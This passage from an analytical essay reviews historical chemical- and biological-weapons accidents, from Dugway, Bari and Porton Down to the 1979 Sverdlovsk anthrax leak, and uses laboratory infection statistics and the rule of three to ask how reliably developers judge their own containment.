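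The harm to people is less certain. Doctors who examined local residents reported no sign of nerve agent poisoning, but Deseret News later described their tests as inconclusive. Ray Peck, a Dugway employee who ate a handful of fresh snow the morning after the test, reported years of nervous illness in his family. Nobody has been able to show whether VX caused it.

The sheep deaths are good evidence of overestimation because Stone's answers set out the Army's reasoning, which had visible gaps. Afterward, the Army misstated some things and stayed silent about others. An outside panel, the Interagency Ad Hoc Advisory Committee, reviewed Dugway's procedures and monitoring equipment, and the Army tightened its rules. In 1969 it stopped testing nerve agents in the open air.

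### Weapons that nobody nearby knew about

On 2 December 1943 German bombers raided Bari, an Italian port that supplied the Allied armies. One of the ships they destroyed was the *John Harvey*, an American freighter secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, which the Allies wanted at hand in case Germany used gas first. The mustard, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and lungs, spread through the harbour water and the smoke.

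The men aboard who knew about the cargo died in the raid. Nobody had warned the hospitals, so staff left survivors in clothes soaked with oil and mustard agent. Stewart Alexander, an American doctor with training in chemical warfare, worked out the cause several days later from the injuries and where the victims' ships had been moored.

Casualty figures for Bari often combine mustard casualties with the raid's other casualties. The raid killed about 1,000 servicemen and merchant seamen and perhaps as many civilians, most of them through bombs, fire and drowning. Hospitals treated between 617 and 628 military patients for mustard injuries, depending on the count, and 83 of them had died by the end of the month. Some also had blast injuries or ordinary burns. There is no reliable count of civilians injured by the mustard.

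Hours before the raid, the British air commander, Arthur Coningham, told reporters that he would take it as a personal insult if the Germans sent even one plane over the city. He was overconfident about Bari's air defences, but he was not talking about the mustard. No surviving document seems to record what anyone thought of the risk of leaving the *John Harvey* in a crowded harbour. The American records of the disaster stayed secret until 1959.

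The United States, which governed Okinawa until 1972, began storing chemical weapons there in the early 1960s and kept them secret from the islanders for most of a decade. In July 1969, a weapon containing sarin, another nerve agent, leaked at an American depot on the island. The leak injured 24 people and killed none, according to Smithsonian magazine. Almost all of the injured were American soldiers.

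A newspaper reported the leak on Okinawa about ten days after it happened, which also revealed that the weapons were there. The Army shipped them to Johnston Atoll, a remote Pacific island, in 1971. The leak was a minor control failure and provides little evidence about overconfidence. Okinawans had lived beside the depot for years, but they had no claims of control to question because the weapons had not been officially acknowledged.

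### Two poisonings in laboratories

In October 1951, scientists at Porton Down began testing sarin on volunteer servicemen. The first bad reaction came in February 1953. On 27 April, John Kelly fell into a coma after a dose of 300 milligrams, but he recovered. The scientists cut the dose to 200 milligrams and continued the tests.

Nine days after Kelly's coma, the scientists put 200 milligrams of sarin on cloth covering the arm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old RAF mechanic who was to receive 15 shillings and some leave. He died the same day. Reducing the dose by a third would have made the test safe only if men differed little in their sensitivity to sarin, and the scientists could not establish that from one coma. They presumably did not expect to kill anyone, so this looks like an honest misjudgement, though they made it after a serious warning.

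In 1953 a coroner held a secret inquest into Maddison's death and returned a verdict of misadventure. In 1999 the Wiltshire police opened an inquiry into Porton Down's human experiments, in which at least 20,000 servicemen had taken part. Detectives interviewed more than 700 veterans or relatives, some of whom said that Porton had tricked them into volunteering. The inquiry led to no prosecutions, but the High Court quashed the 1953 verdict, and in November 2004 a second inquest found that Maddison had been unlawfully killed. The Ministry of Defence challenged the finding, then accepted it in 2006 on the ground of gross negligence, but did not concede that he had taken part without consent. The second verdict suggests that his death was not just bad luck, but it doesn't establish how confident the scientists were, because an inquest jury decides only how someone died.

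The chemist Andrei Zheleznyakov worked in Moscow on Novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret. In May 1987 he breathed in a small amount, reportedly because his ventilation hood had failed. He was unconscious for about ten days and never recovered his health. He had epilepsy, liver disease and weakness in his arms, and could no longer work. He died about five years later.

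The public heard of the accident only in 1992, when Zheleznyakov spoke to reporters and his colleague Vil Mirzayanov revealed the program. Both men had reason to be angry with their former employer, but Mirzayanov's arrest for disclosing state secrets suggests that the program was real. There seems to be no record of how reliable the institute thought its ventilation was, so we know that the ventilation failed but not much about how confident anyone was in it.

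### Destroying the American stockpile

For much of the Cold War, the US military got rid of old chemical weapons by burning them in the open, burying them or sinking them at sea. It kept no precise record of how many it sank or where, according to Smithsonian magazine. Army documents that Deseret News obtained list 362,100 pounds of nerve agent as disposed of at Dugway, nearly three-quarters of the total they list for the open-air program. On the day of the 1968 spray test, staff there also burned 160 gallons of nerve agent in a pit.

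Before the sheep died, members of Congress had been only "vaguely aware" of research on poison gas and germs, according to a speech in the Congressional Record the following year. In 1969 the Army planned to send trainloads of old weapons across the country and sink them in the Atlantic. After protests, it asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy's panel recommended dismantling and destroying most of the weapons on land. The Army still sank a final load of nerve agent rockets in August 1970, because it had already sealed them in concrete and could not easily take them apart. *Dumping of Nerve Gas Rockets in the Ocean* (U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, 1970) records a hearing on that shipment and includes letters from the Academy and the Surgeon General, as well as a report on the hazards of disposal. Congress restricted ocean dumping in 1972.

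In 1985 Congress ordered the Army to destroy the stockpile with "maximum protection" for the public, the workers and the environment. The stockpile held more than 30,000 US tons of chemical agent at nine sites. The first plant, on Johnston Atoll, began work in 1990 and finished in 2000. Destruction began at the largest site, in Utah, in August 1996. Workers at a depot in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, a sarin rocket, on 7 July 2023. The declared stockpile did not include weapons that the military had buried or dumped earlier.

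Several outside bodies could inspect or stop the work. States issued the plants' hazardous waste permits and could attach conditions to them. Federal health officials reviewed the Army's plans. The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, advised on the program from the 1980s and published its reviews. From 1997, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also watched the destruction. Citizens' commissions in the affected states gave residents a formal way to question officials, though the commissions had no veto. Opponents of incineration persuaded Congress to look for alternatives, and the plants in Colorado and Kentucky relied mainly on chemical or biological treatment.

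Inside the plants, automatic monitors sampled the air every few minutes, and separate sampling tubes let a laboratory check whether an alarm was real. In May 2000 a small amount of sarin, well under a gram by the official estimate, escaped through a stack at the Utah plant. Staff were slow to believe the alarm, partly because they had heard so many false ones. Two years later a maintenance worker at the same plant showed symptoms of sarin exposure, and the plant stopped destroying nerve agent for about eight months while managers reviewed its procedures.

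After the stack release, the National Research Council examined the accidents at the Utah and Johnston Atoll plants. It found no release that had harmed the public or the environment, but it expected more incidents and recommended better procedures and training. No worker at the disposal plants is known to have died from exposure to a chemical agent, and no accident there is known to have injured anyone living nearby.

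The disposal program also had problems with candour. The Utah plant's safety manager, Steve Jones, lost his job in 1994 after reporting what he considered serious hazards, and a Labor Department judge later ruled for him against the contractor. Ageing weapons also leaked throughout the program, mostly inside their storage bunkers.

### Why disposal went better

The disposal program did better partly because its task was easier. A spray test has to release nerve agent into the open air, whereas a disposal plant can keep it indoors and handle a little at a time. The disposal staff also knew fairly well what they were destroying, while Zheleznyakov was working with new substances whose effects nobody fully understood. And each weapon the staff destroyed reduced the danger.

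But the Army had also disposed of weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, in open pits and at sea. The weapons were much the same, so the task alone cannot explain why the Army later chose sealed buildings, constant monitoring and long shutdowns. Nobody can compare injury rates for the two periods because the Army kept poor records during the first.

The Army's early estimate for the disposal program was about $2 billion, with a deadline of 1994, but the final cost was roughly $40 billion. The larger budget helped pay for the new methods. A plant manager with a small budget would have found it hard to stop for eight months after one worker fell ill. But much of the extra spending came from demands the Army had not planned for, including stricter permits and the search for alternatives to incineration. Poor management can also cause overruns, so the $40 billion does not measure how much safety the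 program bought.

Outside scrutiny is the best of the three explanations, though a single program can't show how much each one contributed. Scrutiny came before most of the money and did much to push the Army away from dumping. It also makes the good record easier to believe, since state officials, international inspectors and hostile neighbours were all looking for accidents. It did not make the Army's forecasts accurate, as the job finished 29 years late and cost about twenty times the early estimate.

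## What accident counts say about the odds

Estimating how often barriers fail requires a base rate, which is the number of accidents divided by the amount of dangerous work done. The amount of work is usually harder to find than the number of accidents, and the choice of how to measure it can change the answer enormously.

In *Pandora's Gamble*, Young (2023) counts 70 workers in Camp Detrick's safety records who caught infections through their work in 1944 and 1945. *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, by Franz, Parrott and Takafuji, puts the camp's staff at about 3,900 in 1943. If staffing stayed at that level, the rate was about 0.9 infections per 100 staff per year. But many of those people presumably never touched a pathogen. The camp's surgeon, Major Harold Ellingson, estimated in an internal report that 13% to 48% of laboratory workers had caught an infection,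 depending on the microbe they worked with. His figures may span several years, but they are probably higher mainly because they cover only laboratory workers.

The public learned neither rate. In January 1946 the War Department announced that "extreme care" had protected the staff and that there had been only sixty proven infections requiring treatment. It said 52 of these workers had recovered completely and the other eight were recovering satisfactorily. The total may be lower than Young's 70 because some of his cases didn't need treatment. The claim about recovery is harder to defend, because at least nine of the 17 workers who caught brucellosis during the war became permanently disabled or needed a medical discharge, though some of these outcomes may have become clear only after the announcement. The War Department also didn't say how many people had been at risk, so outsiders couldn't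 tell whether sixty was a lot.

Modern reassurances can have the same gap. The Scientist's *Dude, Where's My SARS?* reports that American laboratories told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) of 11 infections over seven years. The CDC reportedly described this as a rate of 1.6 per year, far lower than the general rate of occupational illness in science laboratories. But 1.6 per year is a national count, which can't be meaningfully compared with a rate per worker.

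### Lists of accidents

Most of the available evidence is lists of accidents without denominators. Manheim and Lewis, for example, found their 71 events through what they call a non-systematic search of earlier reviews, books, news stories and government reports. They included only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and left out infections that health workers caught from patients. They describe their count as a lower bound on the number of incidents in the United States, and think it may miss even more incidents in other countries.

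The list has errors and omissions, so anyone using it should check the individual entries. It labels smallpox and cowpox as bacterial, though both are viral, and Rocky Mountain spotted fever as viral, though it is bacterial. Its two entries for foot-and-mouth disease at Plum Island, New York, in 1978 may describe the same outbreak, and one has two columns swapped. The list includes Vector's 1990 Marburg infection but not the one that killed Nikolai Ustinov in 1988. It also omits Dugway's shipments of live anthrax. These problems barely weaken the paper's argument that many such events go unrecorded, but they would distort any rate calculated from the list.

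The dates would distort it more. Of the 71 events, 28 fall in the four years from 2003 to 2006, and only 18 in the 28 years before that. The now-defunct Sunshine Project asked many universities for their unpublished accident records from 2003 to 2006, and some complied. Research on dangerous pathogens also grew after the 2001 anthrax letters, but Manheim and Lewis think missing records are the likelier reason for the small number of earlier events.

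*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found a larger total of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021. Eight were fatal, and the study attributed 69% of the incidents to staff errors in following procedures. Garbuglia and colleagues warn that the true number is probably higher because no system requires laboratories worldwide to report incidents.

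Even the number of laboratories is uncertain. Published worldwide counts of biosafety level 4 laboratories, those with the highest containment level, range from 43 to 110, and at least one count includes buildings still under construction. An accident rate per laboratory could therefore be wrong by a factor of two and a half, even if the list of accidents were complete.

Lists of accidents also omit events that appear in other lists. A review of published medical papers found only 3 of the 71 accidents that Manheim and Lewis list. *Assessing the evidence for effective biosafety risk management in Coxiella burnetii research* mentions a catalogue of journal articles and government reports that found no laboratory infections with Q fever from 2001 to 2021. Manheim and Lewis list several from those years, all in the United States. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some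 and counting how many of them they catch again. Applied to these lists, the same method would give a very large number of unrecorded accidents, but it requires random samples, and these lists are far from random. The poor overlap is still good evidence that none of the lists is close to complete.

### Two American infection rates

A few datasets do have a denominator. Two of them come from American laboratories at biosafety level 3, one step below the highest. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used these two in an argument about dangerous influenza research. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about catastrophic risks, quotes both datasets in *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?* (2020).

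One dataset covers laboratories that handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most strictly. These laboratories had four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least 0.2% per laboratory per year. The other dataset covers the in-house laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had three infections in 634,500 working hours between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, that is three infections in 317 worker-years, or about one per 100 full-time workers per year.

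Three infections are too few to give a precise rate. With the usual 95% margin of error, NIAID's underlying rate could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 infections per 100 worker-years.

The two rates also differ by more than chance can easily explain. A laboratory with five full-time workers would have an infection about every 21 years at NIAID's rate, but about every 500 years at the select-agent rate. The gap would be wider for a larger laboratory. Perhaps NIAID noticed more of its own infections than regulators heard about from the laboratories they oversee, but we can't tell from the totals.

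Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, also got different estimates from different sources. He opposes most research on bird flu that spreads through the air. From select-agent reports, he estimated a 20% chance that at least one of ten laboratories would release such a virus over ten years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Reports to the National Institutes of Health, which he obtained under freedom of information law, gave a figure five to ten times higher. If that multiple applies to the yearly rate, the chance of a release over the ten years rises to between 67% and 89%.

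Klotz could not fully explain the difference. Some of the reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) involved tuberculosis, which is not a select agent and may infect laboratory workers more easily. The causes were more similar across his sources, with human error accounting for 79% of 749 select-agent incidents and 67% of the 128 incidents reported to the NIH. Klotz concludes that good building design cannot by itself prevent a release. That seems right, though his percentages depend on how he sorted the incidents, and he counts every failure to kill a pathogen properly as human error.

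### Fort Detrick's infections

The best long-term data on infections in a weapons program come from Fort Detrick. *Germs* gives the often-repeated total of 456 infections and three deaths. *Managing Occupational Exposures to Potential Bioterrorist Agents* (2004), a press release from USAMRIID, the Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick, gives 452 for 1943 to 1969. Manheim and Lewis cite a review of medical records that found 423. The totals probably differ because the people counting accepted different cases. Each total works out to about 16 or 17 infections a year.

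A table in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Health and Safety Risks of the New USAMRIID High-Containment Facilities* (2010) lists infections by decade. The totals are 128 in the 1940s, 205 in the 1950s, 42 in the 1960s, and 11, 3, 6 and 3 in the next four decades. The figures up to 1969 total only 375, partly because the table omits diseases such as psittacosis and valley fever, which Young found in the wartime records. The table also has no workforce figures. After 1969 the institute did only defensive research, which less often involves highly concentrated microbes, so some of the later decline came from less dangerous work.

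The decline during the weapons years is easier to interpret, because the safety measures arrived at different times. Rusnak, Kortepeter and colleagues found in *Risk of occupationally acquired illnesses from biological threat agents in unvaccinated laboratory workers* (2004) that protective measures and training alone prevented most infections with anthrax, glanders and plague, diseases that usually take a fairly large dose to make someone ill. For example, Detrick had 23 cases of skin anthrax in 1944 and 1945. After staff began wearing long-sleeved gowns and taped gloves, it had two cases from 1948 to 1952, according to the National Research Council's *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research* (2011).

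After safety cabinets came into use in 1950, Detrick still averaged 15 infections a year of tularemia, a disease that about ten inhaled bacteria can cause. The average fell to one after a better vaccine arrived in 1959. Q fever fell from 3.4 infections a year to almost none after its vaccine arrived in 1965, and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a viral disease, fell from 1.9 a year to 0.6 after its vaccine arrived in 1963. For one severe form of tularemia, a rate is also available, and it fell from 5.7 to 0.27 cases per 1,000 employees at risk.

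Detrick was also acquiring more airtight cabinets in the 1960s, so the vaccines may not explain the whole drop in infections. But infections with each disease fell when its own vaccine arrived, in three different years, and better cabinets would not explain that timing. Against the most infectious microbes, the cabinets protected workers less well than Arnold Wedum had thought possible, probably because some workers did not keep up the skills needed to use them properly.

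By the end of the century the rate was much lower. USAMRIID confirmed five infections from 1989 to 2002, when more than 350 people worked in its laboratories each year.

| Workforce | Infections | Exposure | Infections per 100 worker-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp Detrick, all staff, 1944–1945 | 70 | about 7,800 worker-years, if staffing stayed at its 1943 level | 0.90 |
| NIAID laboratories, 1982–2003 | 3 | 317 worker-years | 0.95 |
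| USAMRIID laboratories, 1989–2002 | 5 | at least 4,900 worker-years | 0.10 at most |

Wartime Detrick was less safe than a modern NIAID laboratory. Their infection rates look alike because the Detrick rate is calculated over everyone at the camp.

USAMRIID's science director called its record "an excellent safety record" and gave the numbers of workers and infections, so others can check his claim. The National Research Council's list for the 1990s includes a plague infection and three toxin poisonings that are not among the five. Adding them would bring the rate to a little under 0.2, still well below NIAID's, so the evidence supports this claim of control fairly well.

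### Missing reports

The share of infections that laboratories report depends on how serious the infection is, how the worker caught it, and that year's reporting rules. Because this share varies, analysts can't correct the count with a fixed multiplier, as they could by doubling it if laboratories always reported half of their infections.

A laboratory can overlook a mild fever more easily than a death. A worldwide survey of 3,921 laboratory infections up to 1974 found that 4.2% were fatal. At Detrick the figure was about 0.7%. Antibiotics and vaccines that many of the earlier laboratories lacked must explain part of the difference. But Detrick also tested workers' blood every year, which revealed infections that nobody had noticed, while the survey probably missed a great many mild ones.

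Accident reports also miss infections that start without an obvious accident, so a laboratory with no recorded accidents can still have infected staff. Only 18% of the infections in the survey followed a known accident. For another 21%, the only known link was that the person had worked with the microbe, and for 20% there was no known source.

Changes in reporting can look like changes in safety. American laboratories reported no releases of select agents in 2003, 21 in 2006 and 192 in 2009. The National Research Council attributed the rise at least partly to a growth in research and a very broad definition of "release", which covered any incident that led to medical monitoring or preventive treatment. Of the 395 releases reported over the seven years, only seven led to a known infection. It would be wrong to conclude from these counts that the laboratories went from perfectly safe to dangerous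 in six years, or to cite the zero in 2003 as proof of good containment.

This makes it risky to rank developers by their accident counts. A developer that looks hard for infections and reports all of them will seem worse than one that does neither. For weapons programs, outsiders often had no counts to compare. Wedum's report on Detrick's first decade, *Safety Program at Camp Detrick 1944 to 1953* (1953), was secret, apparently until 1979.

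### An estimate for the Soviet program

No known records give the total number of infections in the Soviet program, so Shulman estimated it. He assumed the program had about 50,000 staff for 20 years, which makes a million worker-years. At NIAID's rate of one infection per 100 worker-years, there would have been 10,000 infections. If only 10,000 scientists faced a comparable risk, the exposure falls to 200,000 worker-years and the estimate falls to 2,000 infections.

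The lower figure is better supported. NIAID's rate applies to people working full time in high-containment laboratories, and most of the 50,000 probably did other work. The program also took years to grow after 1974, so it probably did not have its full staff for two decades.

The rate itself could be too high or too low. The margin of error on NIAID's three infections alone would widen the range to between about 400 and 28,000. USAMRIID's rate would give between 200 and 1,000. On the other hand, Shulman suspects that Soviet safety standards were worse than American ones, and weapons work meant growing pathogens in large amounts.

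Detrick's weapons years may be a better comparison because they involved the same kind of work. If its staff stayed at about 3,900, then 452 infections in 27 years is about 0.4 per 100 staff per year. The same rate among all 50,000 Soviet staff would give about 4,300 infections, which is within Shulman's range. This estimate depends on a single wartime staffing figure, but it includes all staff in both programs.

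Shulman also checked his estimate against Alibek's memoir, while noting doubts about its reliability. Alibek describes many accidents, including twenty glanders infections among scientists, and believed that dozens of staff had died, perhaps more than a hundred. With 2,000 to 10,000 infections, Detrick's death rate would give 13 to 66 deaths, while the 4.2% rate from the worldwide survey would give 84 to 420. Alibek's guess is consistent with these figures, but this is a weak test because almost any guess from a dozen to several hundred would be too.

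The estimate is plausible to within about a factor of ten. It supports the claim that the Soviet program had many infections, probably at least several hundred, but it is not evidence about whether Soviet managers expected fewer.

### Why no deadly pandemic followed

None of these many infections started a deadly pandemic, which Shulman attributes to the fact that almost none of the pathogens could spread widely among people. For an outbreak to keep growing, each patient must infect more than one other person on average. Of the 33 human, animal and crop diseases he lists from the Soviet program, only smallpox and influenza could cause such an outbreak among people in the Soviet Union of the 1980s. There was a vaccine for smallpox, and the influenza strains killed a much smaller share of patients. Young likewise notes that the microbes in Detrick's early work did not pass easily from person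 to person.

This seems to be the right explanation, with one possible exception. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 infected millions, and Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human activity introduced it. It may have come from a vaccine trial, a laboratory accident or, less plausibly, a deliberate release. Nobody has established a link to a weapons program. If a laboratory was responsible, an accident did cause a pandemic, though a fairly mild one.

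The absence of a deadly pandemic is poor evidence of good containment. The risk of a pandemic is the chance of an infection multiplied by the chance that the infection spreads out of control. For anthrax, the chance of uncontrolled spread is close to zero, so even a very careless laboratory would not have started a pandemic. For a new influenza strain that spreads easily, Lipsitch and Inglesby used estimates of 5% to 60%. Multiplying these by NIAID's infection rate gives a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic for each full-time worker each year.

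According to Shulman, the Soviet program wanted pathogens that could cause a deadly pandemic but lacked the technology to make them. He concludes that if a future program succeeded, an accidental release would be more likely than deliberate use, because such a weapon would also kill the people of the country that used it.

### The rule of three

A developer that has had no accidents has no rate to calculate, but statisticians can still work out how large a risk is consistent with its record. If the chance of an accident is p each year, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is approximately 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. If the yearly risk were any higher, the chance of at least one accident in those n years would have been at least 95%.

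For a facility with 50 clean years, the rule gives 3 ÷ 50, or 6% a year. At that risk, an accident would happen about once every 17 years, which few people would call safe, yet about one facility in 22 would get through 50 years without one. At a risk of 2% a year, more than a third would. The true risk may be far lower than 6%, but the clean record cannot show that it is. A developer trying to show a risk below 1 in 1,000 by this method would need 3,000 clean years, or 100 similar facilities with 30 clean years each.

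The trials can be years, shipments, infections or an AI developer's evaluation runs (single attempts by a model at a test task). Detrick had more than 145 infections between 1943 and 1950, none of them fatal. By the rule of three, the fatality rate could still have been as high as 3 ÷ 145, or about 2%. The first worker died in 1951, and three of the roughly 300 infections from then until 1969 were fatal, or about 1%. Anyone who took the early record as proof that infections at Detrick did not kill would have been wrong within a year, though there is no sign that Wedum took it that way.

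The rule assumes that the danger stays the same from one trial to the next, so a facility that switches to a more infectious pathogen has to start counting again. It also assumes that observers would have heard of any accident. If they would hear of only half, 50 clean years count as only about 25, and the highest risk consistent with the record doubles to about 12%. If they would hear of one in ten, it rises to nearly 60%. Klotz found no reported incidents at biosafety level 4 in the National Institutes of Health records, but laboratories had to report only incidents involving genetically engineered pathogens. He thought it highly likely that other incidents had occurred.

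## What secrecy did to safety: the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax after spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. At least 68 died by most accounts. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and never officially withdrew that explanation. Outsiders eventually proved the leak without the government's records of the outbreak.

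### The missing filter

The usual explanation comes from Alibek, the Biopreparat official who later defected. Compound 19 produced dried anthrax around the clock, and only filters on the exhaust pipes kept the dust out of the open air. By his account, a technician removed a clogged filter at the end of a shift and left a note asking for a new one. The supervisor, Lieutenant Colonel Nikolai Chernyshov, did not copy the note into the logbook. The next shift's manager read the logbook, saw nothing unusual and started the machines. Alibek writes in his memoir that several hours passed before a worker noticed, but in PBS's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, an interview under his original name, he put the gap at an hour and a half at most. The workers reported the problem to several senior officers, but nobody informed the city.

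Alibek was not there, but heard the story from people who had worked at the site and from officers who ran the clean-up. In 1984 a colleague repeated it in front of Chernyshov, who turned red, said nothing and walked out. His reaction is fairly good evidence that he blamed himself. Other Russian accounts describe a fault in the air-handling system, and the government has never published a report on the cause.

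Some of Alibek's details are wrong. He dates the leak to Friday 30 March and says nearly all the night shift at a nearby ceramics factory died within a week. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) presents strong evidence for Monday 2 April and identifies only 18 patients who worked at the factory, which had about 1,500 daytime employees.

If the filter story is roughly right, a city's safety depended on one officer copying out a note. Alibek also recalls that in 1981 General Vladimir Lebedinsky, who by then ran the army's biological weapons directorate, toured a Biopreparat plant and looked through the sealed windows around its inner zone. Lebedinsky joked that it was "a hell of a lot of glass" and that the army's installations managed without it. A Communist Party official beside him replied that with the glass, the army might have avoided Sverdlovsk.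 Alibek is the only source for this exchange. If he remembered it correctly, the general in charge was still overestimating the army's barriers two years after they had failed.

The number of deaths is uncertain too. The figure of 68 comes from a list that the Russian government drew up from KGB records to compensate families. Meselson and colleagues removed three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which left 66. A scientist from the site told Alibek that 105 had died, and Manheim and Lewis also give a figure above 100. The field team interviewed residents of Compound 32, the army base next to Compound 19, and found no deaths there that were missing from the list. It did no interviews in Compound 19 itself. Only five of the roughly 5,000 people who lived there are on the list, and any missing deaths were probably among them.

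### The meat story

The official story had some truth in it. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city died of it that April. The authorities also behaved as though meat were the cause. Posters warned against uninspected meat, and officials at checkpoints burned meat coming from the south. Police shot stray dogs. According to Alibek, the authorities jailed several black-market traders for selling bad meat.

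City doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the leak. By then at least 21 of the 66 had died, according to the dates Meselson and colleagues collected. At least 27 of the 66 did not fall ill until 12 April or later. Antibiotics are very effective against inhaled anthrax if people take them before symptoms appear. If senior officers knew of the leak within hours, as Alibek says, they could have given the doctors time to treat many of these people. Nobody can say how many would have lived. Thousands of people were in the path of the cloud, and they would have needed a long course of treatment because spores can survive in the lungs for weeks.

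Alibek also blames the cover-up for new infections. City workers hosed down roofs and trees, which he thinks threw settled spores back into the air. Meselson and colleagues considered this unlikely, because spores on the ground do not easily become airborne again. In experiments, monkeys had fallen ill up to about 90 days after breathing in spores, so a single release could account for the late cases.

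News of the outbreak reached the West through a Russian émigré newspaper in October 1979, and the United States soon suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to look at its evidence. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that he was sceptical, because most of the reports were second-hand and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. U.S. intelligence agencies were also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain", a charge that Meselson and other investigators later found to be unsubstantiated.

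Meselson went to Moscow for talks in 1986, and in April 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their case in the United States. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), a memo to the CIA's deputy director, lists a public session at the National Academy of Sciences and others planned at two universities. Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. His 1994 paper describes his group's earlier view more cautiously, as a belief that the Soviet doctors' case was plausible but needed more evidence.

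American intelligence correctly identified the source of the leak but wrongly reported an explosion. Its analysts also thought that inhaled anthrax always killed quickly, so they blamed the later deaths on meat from infected cattle. The 1950s monkey experiments would have corrected this belief, but investigators rediscovered them only years later.

The success of the 1988 visit astonished Alibek. Lebedinsky had asked him to endorse the delegation's paper, and he had refused because he thought no competent epidemiologist would believe it. People would hardly have kept eating bad meat for weeks after the first deaths, and most of the victims were men, even though women and children ate meat too.

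Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and became president of Russia in 1991. In February 1992 he told President Bush that an accident at a biological weapons site had caused the outbreak. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause". When asked why he had not said so before, he said nobody had asked him. His admission was important because he had been there and gained little by making it. But he was repeating what the KGB had told him, and he produced no evidence. The head of his disarmament committee then publicly doubted that the infection had come from the military site.

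### Where the victims had been

Bad meat and a leak would cause different patterns of illness. Bad meat would sicken people across the area where traders sold it, often several in one household, while a cloud of spores would sicken people along a narrow strip downwind, including visitors.

Meselson's team went to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team started from the compensation list and checked it against 61 matching grave markers and local pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Relatives and friends of 43 of the dead described where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill, and the team gathered similar accounts for nine survivors. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that the autopsies pointed to inhaled spores.

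The researchers then mapped where 66 patients, including some survivors, had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. They knew where each of these patients lived and worked. On the map, 57 of the 66 fell in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived inside it. Mapping those three at their homes improved the fit a little, but 57 was already far more than the meat story could easily explain.

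Five men who lived and worked outside the strip helped the researchers date the leak. They had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, inside the strip, and went home each evening. The classes began at 8:30 on Monday 2 April, and diary notes confirmed the day, so the men could hardly have breathed in the spores before Monday. The first known patient fell ill on Wednesday. Alibek suggests that the KGB may have altered the medical reports to hide a leak on the previous Friday, but that probably would not have changed a private diary.

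The city's airport recorded the wind every three hours. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. For the rest of April, fewer than 2% of the readings showed a wind from that direction. The strip is therefore unlikely to have lined up with Monday's wind by chance.

Once mapped, the animal deaths counted against the meat story, though they had been the best evidence for it. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, all of which lay where the strip would run if extended into the countryside. In Abramovo, the farthest village at 50 kilometres from Compound 19, the first two sheep died on 5 April. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered in another village on 28 March, which would be too early for the leak, but the team found no diagnosis of anthrax for that animal.

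In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior Russian defence official, repeated the military's denial. He said that people had fallen ill 50 kilometres away, but the cases there, at Abramovo, were sheep and a cow. He said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but five of its residents are on the list of the dead. He also said that a single release would have killed all its victims within two or three days, which the monkey experiments contradict. Finally, he said that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax, which would be odd if a bomb had exploded. However, the filter account involves no bomb, and a plant could have handled more than one strain.

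A better objection is that a leak should have caused most illness close to the site. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it thins. They calculated that the dose along its centre fell 40-fold between 300 metres and three kilometres from the source, while the total dose across its width fell only fourfold. The answer is reasonable, though the team did not know exactly where people inside the two compounds had been.

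The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. American military experts thought this absurdly low, and a 1986 defence intelligence report had put the release at up to 10 kilograms. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many spores it takes to kill a person. For the higher figure, about 150 times the lower one, the team assumed that the lethal dose was larger and that everyone is equally susceptible. A tiny leak could have come from legal vaccine research or from a large plant, so Alibek's testimony that Compound 19 mass-produced anthrax is better evidence of what the site was for than the amount released.

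Alibek told PBS that a wind blowing into the city would have killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. That estimate seems much too high. Between 1% and 2% of the ceramics workers fell ill. At that rate, exposing every resident of Sverdlovsk would have made 12,000 to 24,000 people ill, and a cloud that narrow would have missed most of them. A different wind could still have caused many more deaths, and nothing in Alibek's account suggests that anyone at the plant considered the wind.

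### Four effects of secrecy

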